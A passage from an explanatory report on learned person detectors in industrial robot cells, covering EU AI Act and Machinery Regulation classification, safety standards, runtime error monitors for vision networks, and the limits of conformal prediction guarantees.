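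Using two different networks is better, and using two cameras with different views is better still. But suppliers often start from the same public datasets, and even general-purpose models from different companies sometimes fail on the same questions. A supplier that wants credit for a second learned channel should have to measure how often both channels miss the same person, rather than just multiplying their separate miss rates.

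The most convincing second safety channel works on a different physical principle from the camera, such as measuring distance with a laser. It fails for different reasons, so a glove that causes an error in the camera system is unlikely to cause one in the laser system as well.

### Which models European law covers

Whether a separate safety system contains a picking model's errors also partly determines whether the model faces special rules in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest obligations, apart from outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and machinery law requires an outside body to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026.

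Under Recital 7, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI provided solely for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't qualify. A model that finds brackets exists to automate picking, so the recital appears to exclude most picking models.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, use a person detector that stops a robot arm as their example of a safety component in machinery.

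The amendment kept the other branch of the definition, under which a component also counts if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its provider intended. The draft guidelines predate the amendment but discuss this branch at length. In one example, an AI system meant only to make a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Another example is a system that aims a crop sprayer and might not properly account for people nearby. The European Commission includes false negatives and misclassifications among the relevant failures, but the danger must be more than theoretical.

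On this reasoning, a picking model behind a fence that keeps people out and contains flying parts isn't a safety component, because its failure endangers no one. The same model might be a safety component if the robot hands sharp brackets to a worker. The classification would depend on the cell, which the company that trained the model may never see. Even a picking model whose failure could injure someone wouldn't be high-risk unless the product also met the condition about outside assessment, which an ordinary picking cell may not.

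VDMA, the German machinery industry's association, wanted the AI Act to define safety components more narrowly. It proposed covering only components that a product can work without, or that ordinary components could replace. A picking robot can't work without its picking model, so this wording would probably have excluded picking models even where their errors could injure someone. Lawmakers didn't add it to the AI Act, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has the same limit in its own definition of a safety component.

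### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation from the law firm Osborne Clarke (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), stresses that manufacturers get no transition period, so a machine that reaches the market on or after that date has to comply.

The regulation requires an outside assessment for six categories of product, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover safety components and embedded systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which matters a great deal for cameras.

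Engineers normally train a person detector and fix its weights before installing it, so the network stays the same until someone updates it. Launer and Karrasch say that such a system falls outside the category because it has finished training and no longer develops.

The regulation's wording supports them well. IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, quotes a passage requiring manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's self-evolving behaviour during its lifecycle, and a frozen network has no intended evolution. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every learned model were self-evolving, there would be little need for the regulation to mention both.

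Mücke and Hubert (2025) similarly conclude that a YOLO-family detector trained once before use doesn't adapt in operation. But they were discussing the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so their conclusion doesn't establish what the Machinery Regulation means.

Organisations that assess machines tend to read the term more broadly. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* includes any machine learning software that works by generalising from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. The institute's example is a safety camera that detects people around robots. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the unpredictability comes from the learning itself, whenever it took place. Both organisations sell services to companies that need to comply, so the broad reading brings them more business, while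 Launer and Karrasch advise manufacturers, who would save money under the narrow reading.

Although the narrow reading is closer to the wording, the broad reading better matches the hazard. Continued learning wasn't necessary for the detectors in the hand and road tests to fail. A factory can still introduce unfamiliar inputs, such as new gloves, after a network's weights are frozen. The Machinery Regulation also lists uncertainty in risk assessment methods as a reason for putting products that pose a serious risk in the strictest group, and that uncertainty applies equally to frozen networks. Intertek adds that only a small subset of AI applications keep learning in operation, so a category limited to them would cover very few products.

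The AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if outside assessment is required. A frozen person detector that falls outside the "self-evolving" category might therefore be exempt from both outside assessment and the requirements for high-risk AI, unless it belongs to another listed category.

The Commission has not yet published guidance that could settle the practical question, though such guidance wouldn't bind a court. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the first four chapters of the Commission's guide came out in October 2026 and cover matters such as cybersecurity and vibration. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Manufacturers have until 20 January 2027 to comply with the regulation.

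An outside assessment may not examine whether a separate safety system contains the error. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) advise assessors of machines with self-evolving embedded systems to assess only those systems rather than the complete machine. An assessor could therefore approve the person detector without considering whether it shares a lamp with the picking camera or whether a thrown bracket could reach the worker. The manufacturer remains responsible for both questions.

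### Simpler rules or weaker ones?

Before the omnibus, a learned person detector in a robot cell was due to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Hartmut Rauen, VDMA's deputy executive director, called this "burdensome double regulation" and said uncertainty about the AI Act was delaying industrial AI (PlasticPortal.eu, *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*).

EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment of the AI component under the AI Act. The case for this simplification is that one company builds the whole machine, so it makes sense for engineers who know about crushed hands and stopping distances to judge the AI along with everything else.

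The omnibus therefore moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the detailed high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters including accuracy, data, quality management and monitoring after sale. It must do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

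In a position paper written during the negotiations, VDMA itself warned that this kind of compromise could cause more confusion than it removed. It said it would rather keep the original rules.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects for different reasons. In Social Europe, it describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people but doesn't recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The system gives no warning and leaves no record that would let anyone find out why it failed. The driver brakes just in time. The confederation fears that no AI-specific legal duties will apply to machinery until 2028, that the replacement rules will be weaker, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" will exclude some systems altogether. Manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but the confederation replies that a standard can't create a protection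 that the law doesn't guarantee.

Its complaint about the wait needs some qualification. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait even if it had not been moved. The general safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation still apply during the wait. A picking model that hands parts to people would also be a better example than the forklift of a system that the new definition might exclude, since an emergency brake plainly has a safety purpose.

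The union's argument about duplication is stronger. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine the paperwork, and Launer and Karrasch explain that a single set of technical documents could cover the whole machine. Lawmakers could have relied on those provisions and kept the requirements in force through the AI Act.

Whether protection gets weaker now depends on delegated acts that have not yet been published. Their effect on record-keeping will be a good test, because a silent error leaves so little evidence. Launer and Karrasch say the Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving or autonomous control systems to record data on safety-related decisions. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, a fixed camera that misses a worker may fall outside this recording requirement too.

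### Standards for AI in safety functions

Laws of this kind set goals, and technical standards usually explain how to meet them. For learned safety functions, the explanation is incomplete.

The older functional safety standards offer little guidance on AI. ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for it, and DGUV found none in IEC 61508 or the related IEC 62061. KANBrief (2021), the journal of Germany's occupational safety and standardisation commission, warned about relying on machine learning to keep people away from moving parts. It said that designers of systems such as neural networks couldn't satisfactorily explain the systems' behaviour, even after the event. ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report (ISO, 2021), explains how to consider machine learning when assessing a machine's risks, but expressly excludes AI in safety-related sensors.

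ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. In a robot cell, the first two require different evidence. A learned detector that stops the arm needs evidence about its own errors, while a picking model guarded by a scanner needs evidence that the scanner and the other measures contain its errors. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements for a manufacturer to meet.

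Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should go further. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses of AI, and Part 2 will give guidance. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, which seems sensible because the older standards offer little on neural networks.

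Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. None of the three parts appears to be in force as of early December. Even after publication, a technical specification wouldn't by itself give a manufacturer the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard gives.

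Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise that manufacturers still have to carry out a risk assessment based on current technical standards, and should take account of the state of science to avoid liability. For a learned person detector, that science includes published tests in which gloves, postures and reflective strips caused detectors to fail.

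## Monitors that try to catch errors while the robot runs

A person detector that fails on gloves or unusual postures might still be usable near people if another program, called a runtime monitor, could detect its failures. The monitor leaves the detector unchanged, calculates a score for each picture and warns the controller when the score crosses a threshold. To be useful, it has to raise an alarm for most errors and stay off for most correct outputs. Current monitors do not do both reliably, especially on unfamiliar pictures.

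### Scoring how unusual a picture is

The simplest score is the confidence that the network already produces. For a classifier with confidences p₁ to p_K, the maximum softmax score is

S_max = max(p₁, …, p_K)

and the monitor raises an alarm when it is low. This takes almost no extra computing, but it has the same weakness as softmax itself, which responds only to the leads between classes.

The energy score uses the raw scores z₁ to z_K and keeps their overall level:

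S_energy = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

(Some papers reverse the sign.) The difference shows up when every raw score drops by the same amount.

| Raw scores (bracket, screw, hand) | Maximum softmax | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| −4, −7, −8 | 0.94 | −3.93 |

If familiar parts usually have an energy score near 4, the second picture would set off an energy alarm but not a confidence alarm. The energy score helps only if the unfamiliar object produces low raw scores. A forearm in a grey sleeve whose features match a bracket's gets the same raw scores as a bracket, and therefore the same energy score.

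Distance scores skip the raw scores and use the features h(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before them. The best-known version is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c in training, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose brackets average 10 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 on a second, unrelated feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An object at (12, 4) has D² = (2/2)² = 1, which is ordinary. An object at (10, 6) is also 2 units from the average, but it has D² = (2/0.5)² = 16. A simpler version measures the distance to the nearest few training examples.

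Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers at this setting. Scores calculated from the classifiers' outputs, including maximum softmax and energy, let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures on average.

### A new picture isn't always a wrong answer

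A monitor that recognised every unfamiliar image might still fail to protect a worker. Guérin and colleagues argue that networks are sometimes wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones, so researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it stops rather than the novelty it detects.

They tested the argument by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which collection each image came from. They combined two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases. It did worse with blur, changed brightness and deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

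The share of errors a novelty detector catches depends heavily on the mix of familiar and new pictures. Suppose a network gets 800 of 10,000 familiar pictures wrong, and all 10,000 pictures of new objects wrong. A perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,800 errors, or 93%. If only 100 pictures show new objects, it catches 100 of 900, or 11%. In a factory where most pictures are familiar, even a perfect novelty detector could therefore miss most of the errors.

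Haider and colleagues found the same gap between novelty and danger in tests on a simulated robot arm. Three novelty detectors separated normal runs from altered ones well, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90, but they were much less reliable at warning of dangerous drops in time to prevent them. On average, they gave a timely alarm for only 52% to 65% of the preventable drops and raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of the other cases.

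*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, points out that some outputs are never exactly right, so anyone judging a monitor by whether it detects errors has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Misplacing a wrist by 2 centimetres may be harmless, while misplacing it by 50 centimetres may not be. Testing for errors also requires pictures with known correct answers, which nobody has for situations nobody has thought of. Novelty detection is attractive because it might give a warning in those situations too.

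Guérin later helped write a paper that finds a place for both approaches. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put three monitors in a row around a network that finds runways in pictures taken from a landing aircraft:

- A rule-based check tests whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for.
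- A novelty check compares each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with the training pictures.
- An error check tests whether the network's internal numbers fall within the ranges they had when it was right.

The rule-based check is the easiest to verify because it contains no learned model. A robot cell could use a similar check, such as a light meter that stops the arm when a lamp fails. The novelty check would be less useful for detecting a new type of glove, because the glove barely changes the average brightness of an image of the whole workbench.

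In the runway project, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures (64%) met the conditions in which the system was supposed to work, so the team removed the rest before training.

Guérin and colleagues also found a simple way to improve monitors. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the network's training pictures, including the few the network still gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the share of errors one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

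### Can the scores even detect novelty?

Guérin and colleagues object to novelty detection as a goal. Li and Lu's team argues that the usual scores can't reliably detect novelty, partly because of feature collapse.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. Larger models do better, but performance improves slowly with size. The researchers gave a simple classifier the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage no real monitor has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, its error stayed above 5% on a difficult test.

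The distance scores also use too many features. When the researchers kept only the features that best separated one unfamiliar collection from the familiar pictures, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one collection made detection worse on others. Tuning a monitor to recognise one new type of glove could therefore make it less sensitive to later types.

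Part of this criticism matters less for a robot. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a familiar picture gets a high uncertainty score, for example because it contains two objects and either label would be reasonable. That alarm may be useful in a safety monitor, because a network that gives two parts similar scores is more likely to pick the wrong one. The other part of the criticism is just as serious for robots, because the monitor raises no alarm when the network is confident about an unfamiliar object.

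The team tested several proposed repairs:

- **Combining scores.** Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped on some collections but not consistently.
- **Measuring disagreement between plausible models.** Ensembles do this, for example. The team argues that it becomes less useful as familiar training data accumulate, because the models come to agree.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a collection of outside pictures.** This improved most tests with new kinds of object, but it cut accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%.
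- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else" could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

The third repair would be a poor tradeoff in a factory, where familiar parts under different lighting are more common than entirely new objects. The fourth is worth trying for objects that engineers can list in advance, such as the gloves in the supplier's catalogue.

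Some poor results come from mistakes in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used test included one of the network's training classes among the "unfamiliar" pictures. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. According to the paper, this problem is separate from the one Li and colleagues describe, and the two findings are compatible. An engineer choosing a monitor should check what its published score measured.

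### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

If novelty predicts errors poorly, a monitor could learn from the errors themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues took this approach with Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), published in March 2026. KGFP compares the internal features of a person detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabeled images.

The researchers ran the detector on about 64,000 photographs of people. They labelled a photograph "safe" if the detector found everyone in it and "unsafe" if it missed at least one person. They then trained additional networks to turn the detector's features and DINO's features into two lists of 64 numbers, a and b. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

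s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training pushes s towards 1 for safe photographs and towards −1 for unsafe ones, and the monitor accepts a photograph if s is above 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so s is close to 0. The designers therefore expect the monitor to raise an alarm by default when a strange picture produces meaningless features.

The table shows the share of people the detector found in the photographs each monitor accepted. "Nearest neighbours" is a simple distance score. ViM measures how far the features lie outside the directions in which training features normally vary.

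| Pictures | No monitor | KGFP | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Handmade figures | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| Average of all six unfamiliar styles | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% | 32.4% |

On ordinary photographs, KGFP clearly outperformed the other monitors. Part of its advantage came from training on labelled errors, which the distance scores did not use. A simpler network trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so comparing the two models also helped considerably.

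Most of KGFP's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar styles. Its average was only 1.4 points above the nearest-neighbour score's, and it did worse than simple scores on handmade figures and sketches. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary photographs and unfamiliar styles, but its detailed results show 34.2% for unfamiliar styles. Sketches and tattoos of people are rare in factories, but bad weather, another of the six styles, is the closest to a smeared lens or a failing lamp. In the bad-weather pictures that KGFP accepted, the detector still missed 28.6% of the people.

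Errors that the monitor misses are the most dangerous, because the image has passed two checks. A controller that speeds up the robot when the monitor raises no alarm would also speed it up in these cases.

#### What the accepted pictures leave out

KGFP leaves the detector's output unchanged, so it never finds a person the detector missed. The rise from 64.3% to 84.5% comes entirely from excluding the pictures it rejects. A monitor could reach 84.5% by rejecting a fifth of the pictures or two thirds of them, but rejecting two thirds would leave a robot standing still most of the time.

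The researchers set the threshold so that KGFP would reject about 5% of safe photographs. They don't report what share of all photographs it rejected. They kept the same threshold for the unfamiliar styles, where KGFP may reject far more or far fewer than 5% of the safe pictures.

Counting people rather than pictures can also make a monitor look better than it would be in a robot cell. Suppose a detector processes 90 pictures of one person each and finds 81 of them. It also processes ten crowd scenes of 12 people each and finds 50 of the 120 people. Overall, it finds 131 of 210 people, or 62%. A monitor that only rejected the crowd scenes would raise this to 81 of 90, or 90%, but it would catch none of the nine misses in the single-person pictures.

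Recognising crowds could account for some of KGFP's gain, because its test photographs averaged four people each, but the monitor probably does more than that. A robot cell usually contains one or two workers, so a supplier that wants to use such a monitor should report its results separately for pictures of one person, along with the share of pictures the monitor rejected.

### How many false alarms does it take?

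*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), published in October, reports false alarms much more fully. It describes a monitor for a detector that finds road users in laser measurements. The false alarm rates don't apply to a robot cell, which uses cameras in a factory, but the problem of catching objects that the detector missed is the same.

TRIM condenses the detector's internal activity into simple statistics, such as averages and maximums, and tracks them over four frames covering 1.5 seconds. A small network then estimates the probability that the detector has missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. The detector had missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

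The researchers also tried raising an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score in a frame was low. This method had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than chance. They suggest this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes a high top score more likely. If a detector finds nine cars and misses a cyclist, its highest score may be 0.95, while a correctly detected lone car in the distance might score 0.6. The alarm would go off for the lone car but not for the missed cyclist. Likewise, in a robot cell, a score of 0.97 for a worker at the bench doesn't show whether the detector has missed a second worker crouching behind it.

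The best version of TRIM had an AUROC of 0.704. A version that used only one frame at a time reached 0.686, so following the scene over time helped a little. The table converts the published rates into frame counts.

| Share of misses caught | Frames with misses caught | Frames with misses not caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 459 | about 1,220 | 27% |
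| 80% | 734 | 184 | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 92 | about 3,270 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 46 | about 3,870 | 18% |

When TRIM is set to catch 95% of the misses, it raises false alarms in 75.9% of the good frames. About 18% of its alarms are then correct, compared with 15% for frames chosen at random, so an alarm at this setting carries very little information. When set to catch 99% of the misses, every version tested raised false alarms in at least 92% of the good frames.

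Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an extra signal that needs little computation, not as a safety device in its own right. Its final calculation takes less than a fifth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor. TRIM predicts misses half a second ahead almost as well as it detects current ones, which would be valuable for an arm that needs time to brake. Some of that accuracy may come from misses that have already begun, because a detector that is missing something now will often still be missing it half a second later.

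The frame counts give every miss equal weight. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes weighing errors by their consequences. It measures the hazard the monitor removes (safety gain), the hazard that remains (residual hazard) and the useful work lost (availability cost). If every frame with a miss counts equally, TRIM at 95% removes 872 units of hazard and leaves 46. In a robot cell, a missed worker half a metre from the gripper should count for far more than one walking past at 5 metres. A monitor that caught 95% of the misses could still leave most of the hazard if the remaining 5% happened close to the arm.

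### What should the robot do when the alarm sounds?

An alarm protects nobody until the robot does something about it, and every possible response costs something.

| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The arm may still reach the worker, but more gently | The cell produces less while the alarm lasts |
| Stop | The arm stops, but may keep hold of trapped fingers | Production stops until the cell restarts |
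| Ask a person | Someone may see the worker, if the arm has already slowed or stopped | Someone interrupts other work to look at a picture |
| Rely on a laser scanner alone | The arm stops if the worker is in the scanner's field | The arm also stops for carts while the alarm lasts |

Slowing the arm is the mildest response, but it considerably shortens the protective distance. In the earlier example cell, the arm moved at 1 m/s and needed 1.19 metres. At 0.25 m/s, with the same brakes, it stops in 0.075 seconds and needs 0.61 metres. The peak force of a free impact also falls in proportion to speed, to about a quarter. But if the detector keeps missing the worker, the arm still won't stop before it reaches them, and even a slow arm can crush a hand against a bench.

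Stopping the robot gives more protection, but false alarms then interrupt production. At 30 pictures a second, a monitor that wrongly rejected 5% of them, the rate Zimmermann and colleagues chose for ordinary photographs, would raise 5,400 false alarms an hour. Many would come from consecutive pictures, so there would be fewer separate stops, but still too many for any production line to work.

Stopping the robot only after several alarms in a row filters out brief false alarms but not lasting ones, such as those caused by a coat on a chair. It also delays the stop. Five pictures take 0.17 seconds, during which a worker and an arm approaching each other at 2.6 m/s come 0.43 metres closer.

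The monitor's own computing time uses up distance in the same way. KGFP has to run DINO as well as the detector, and the researchers suggest checking only some frames to save time. If the monitor checked every tenth frame, an alarm could come a third of a second late, which uses up as much as 0.87 metres.

Even a timely stop can fail to prevent harm. In the simulation by Haider and colleagues, the fallback was to freeze the arm. The five altered tasks produced 198 dangerous drops, and freezing early enough could have prevented 151 of them. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 time steps before the drop, depending on the task. With the sliding box, freezing could have prevented only 27 of 68 drops, presumably because the box kept sliding whether or not the arm moved. The right response therefore depends on what the robot is doing. For example, an arm that has closed its gripper on a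 hand should open the gripper rather than freeze.

Having an operator check uncertain cases makes sense for picking errors. If the monitor can't reliably identify the part in the gripper, the arm can wait a few seconds while the operator looks at the picture. To protect someone near a moving arm, the robot would have to slow or stop before the operator responded, so the response would only determine when it could resume. Zimmermann and colleagues name alarm fatigue as a key challenge for monitors. An operator who finds that four out of five alarms are false will probably start pressing "continue" without looking.

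The best use of an imperfect monitor seems to be deciding when to fall back on a scanner. The learned detector could let carts through while there was no alarm, and the scanner would take over whenever the alarm sounded. A false alarm would then cause an unnecessary stop only if a cart was passing. The worker would still be unprotected when the detector missed them and the monitor raised no alarm. A factory would have to show that this combination was rare enough, and at TRIM's error rates it would happen too often.

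*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a safety program that assigns each situation a risk level and selects a matching action. Its case study covers seven situations, from a robot working alone, through warning and danger distances, to an emergency. Computer-checked proofs establish properties of the program's decisions for the situation it receives, but they don't establish that this situation matches what is happening in the cell. If the detector misses the only worker there, the program receives "robot working alone" and lets the robot continue, which is the correct response to that input.

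### Monitors on real robot arms

Most monitors tested on real arms in 2025 and 2026 track the robot's task, not the people around it. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested one at Siemens on a cell with two UR7e arms. One arm picks up a reel and hands it to the other, which puts it in a box. The monitor uses only the written instruction and the camera images to estimate the task's stage, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is complete.

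In 40 trials, 18 failures occurred. The monitor detected 15, and the robot recovered from 13 of those using a prepared routine. The robot never started a recovery when nothing was wrong, and it completed 35 of the 40 trials. This is a much better balance between errors caught and false alarms than TRIM's, and the robot used the alarms to finish the job instead of just stopping. However, the sample is small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%, and false recoveries could occur in up to about 7% of trials.

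The monitor also needed examples of the particular tasks. On a deliberately difficult test, its average precision for failures rose from 46% with 52 labelled recordings across four tasks to 72% with 100. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general robotics model from Google DeepMind that received a few examples but no extra training, reached 33%. A factory would therefore have to record and label some of its own failures before relying on such a monitor.

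*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a monitor that avoids that requirement by learning from successful runs and flagging runs that differ from them. It detected kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. This approach is close to novelty detection, and it may work better here than on photographs because a robot repeating one task has only a few ways to succeed. If the gripper is somewhere it has never been at that stage of a successful run, something has probably gone wrong.

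Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines two checks. One tests whether the robot's successive planned movements are consistent, and the other uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. Together they detected more than 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tests with mobile robots that handle objects.

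None of these three monitors would detect a worker whom the person detector had missed, unless the worker also disrupted the task. RoboMonitor takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process each set of pictures. That is fast enough to detect a dropped reel, but that delay would add about half a metre to the protective distance in the example cell.

Fewer tests cover monitors for people beside real arms. In hand experiments by Jalayer and colleagues, an alarm based on disagreement within an ensemble missed most gloved hands when the models had trained on everyday images. Thumm and colleagues included a novelty filter in a system that stopped a real Franka arm before the person could reach it in every test. However, they scored the filter partly on telling human poses from tiger poses (AUROC 0.998), which is much easier than handling a bent or half-hidden worker.

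A monitor also needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision, and the thresholds in these studies come mostly from pictures or runs like those used in training. For RoboMonitor, Ajith and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to decide when the robot should hold back, look again or call a person.

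## Statistical guarantees and the conditions they need

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that keeps errors below a rate the engineer picks in advance. It works with any network, even one whose confidence scores are badly wrong. But it requires new data to resemble the data used to set the threshold, and a new glove or an unusual posture can break that condition. Thumm and colleagues used conformal prediction to calculate a failure rate just inside the PL d range for their camera system. The reliability of that figure depends on the people and movements in their test.

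### An example with nine errors

Suppose a network predicts where a worker's wrist will be 0.4 seconds from now. An engineer compares nine of its predictions with recordings not used in training. The errors are 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6 and 11 centimetres. The engineer wants a region that contains the wrist at least 80% of the time, so they take the eighth-smallest error, 6 centimetres, and use it as the radius of a sphere around every new prediction.

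This works because the next prediction's error, the tenth, is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the ten, if it comes from the same source as the other nine. In eight of those ten cases it is no larger than 6 centimetres, so the wrist is inside the sphere. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, although a worse network would have larger errors and therefore a larger sphere.

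With n recordings and an acceptable error rate ε, the engineer uses the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 recordings for most purposes. With a 90% target, that many recordings typically give a true coverage between 88% and 92%. Since k can't be larger than n, a 99.99% target needs at least 9,999 recordings, and a target of one error in a million needs at least 999,999.

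The same method works for labels. The score is then 1 minus the confidence the network gave the correct class. If the calibrated limit is 0.7, the method returns every class with a confidence of at least 0.3. A robot could wait whenever the method returns both "bracket" and "hand". But if the network labels a forearm "bracket" with a confidence of 0.94, the method returns only "bracket", and the error is still silent. The guarantee allows such errors as long as they are rare enough on average.

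Engineers can also use conformal prediction to set a monitor's alarm threshold, but the guarantee then limits false alarms, not missed errors. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a filter for abusive online comments that flags at most 10% of harmless ones. It caught 70% of the abusive comments in one dataset, but the method does not guarantee that rate. A glove alarm set this way would have a guaranteed limit on false alarms for bare hands, but it could still miss many gloves.

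### When the next error comes from somewhere else

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the combined old and new data is equally likely. Ten wrists picked at random from the same week of work meet this condition, but this no longer holds if the tenth worker wears a glove that appears in none of the recordings. The network might misplace the gloved wrist by 15 centimetres every time, and the 6-centimetre sphere would then never contain it.

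A change in how often familiar inputs appear can also break the condition. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the coverage guarantee failed when only the frequency of each class in a test set changed. The paper recommends collecting new calibration data for each new setting. For a factory with a 99.99% target, that would mean at least 9,999 recordings each time its workers switched to different gloves.

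Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average. Suppose 90% of the hands in a plant are bare and 10% are gloved. A method that always covers the bare hands and never covers the gloved ones still meets a 90% coverage guarantee. Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but it requires enough gloved examples and a reliable way to tell which group a new hand belongs to.

Video makes the condition harder to meet because consecutive frames are nearly identical. *CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating each complete movement as one example. In tests on recordings of people doing assembly-line tasks beside a robot, with a 90% target, the predicted regions contained the whole movement in 89.9% of sequences without collisions.

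The researchers then used the regions to warn of collisions involving two of the operators. This raised the share of collisions caught from 47% to 68%, but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 82% to 65%. Part of the gap between 90% coverage and 68% of collisions caught may come from the warning rule, which ignored a wrist region unless at least a fifth of it overlapped the danger zone. Still, a supplier could truthfully advertise 90% coverage for a system that misses about a third of collisions.

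Shuffling data before splitting it into calibration and test sets can also hide the effect of changes over time. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) randomly divided short stretches of recorded movement between calibration and testing, so both sets came from the same mixture. A factory can't do this with future data, because it has to calibrate the robot before those data exist. *SPARC* states that if the data shift or depend on each other over time, the result is an empirical calibration, not an unconditional guarantee.

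### From two cameras to a verified stop

In April 2026, Thumm and colleagues published a system that builds a three-dimensional skeleton from two camera views and predicts its next 0.4 seconds in ten steps. The first network estimates how uncertain each joint's position is in each view. The software carries that uncertainty into the skeleton, so a wrist that looks blurred in one view has a less certain position in space. The second network gives an uncertainty for each joint at each predicted step.

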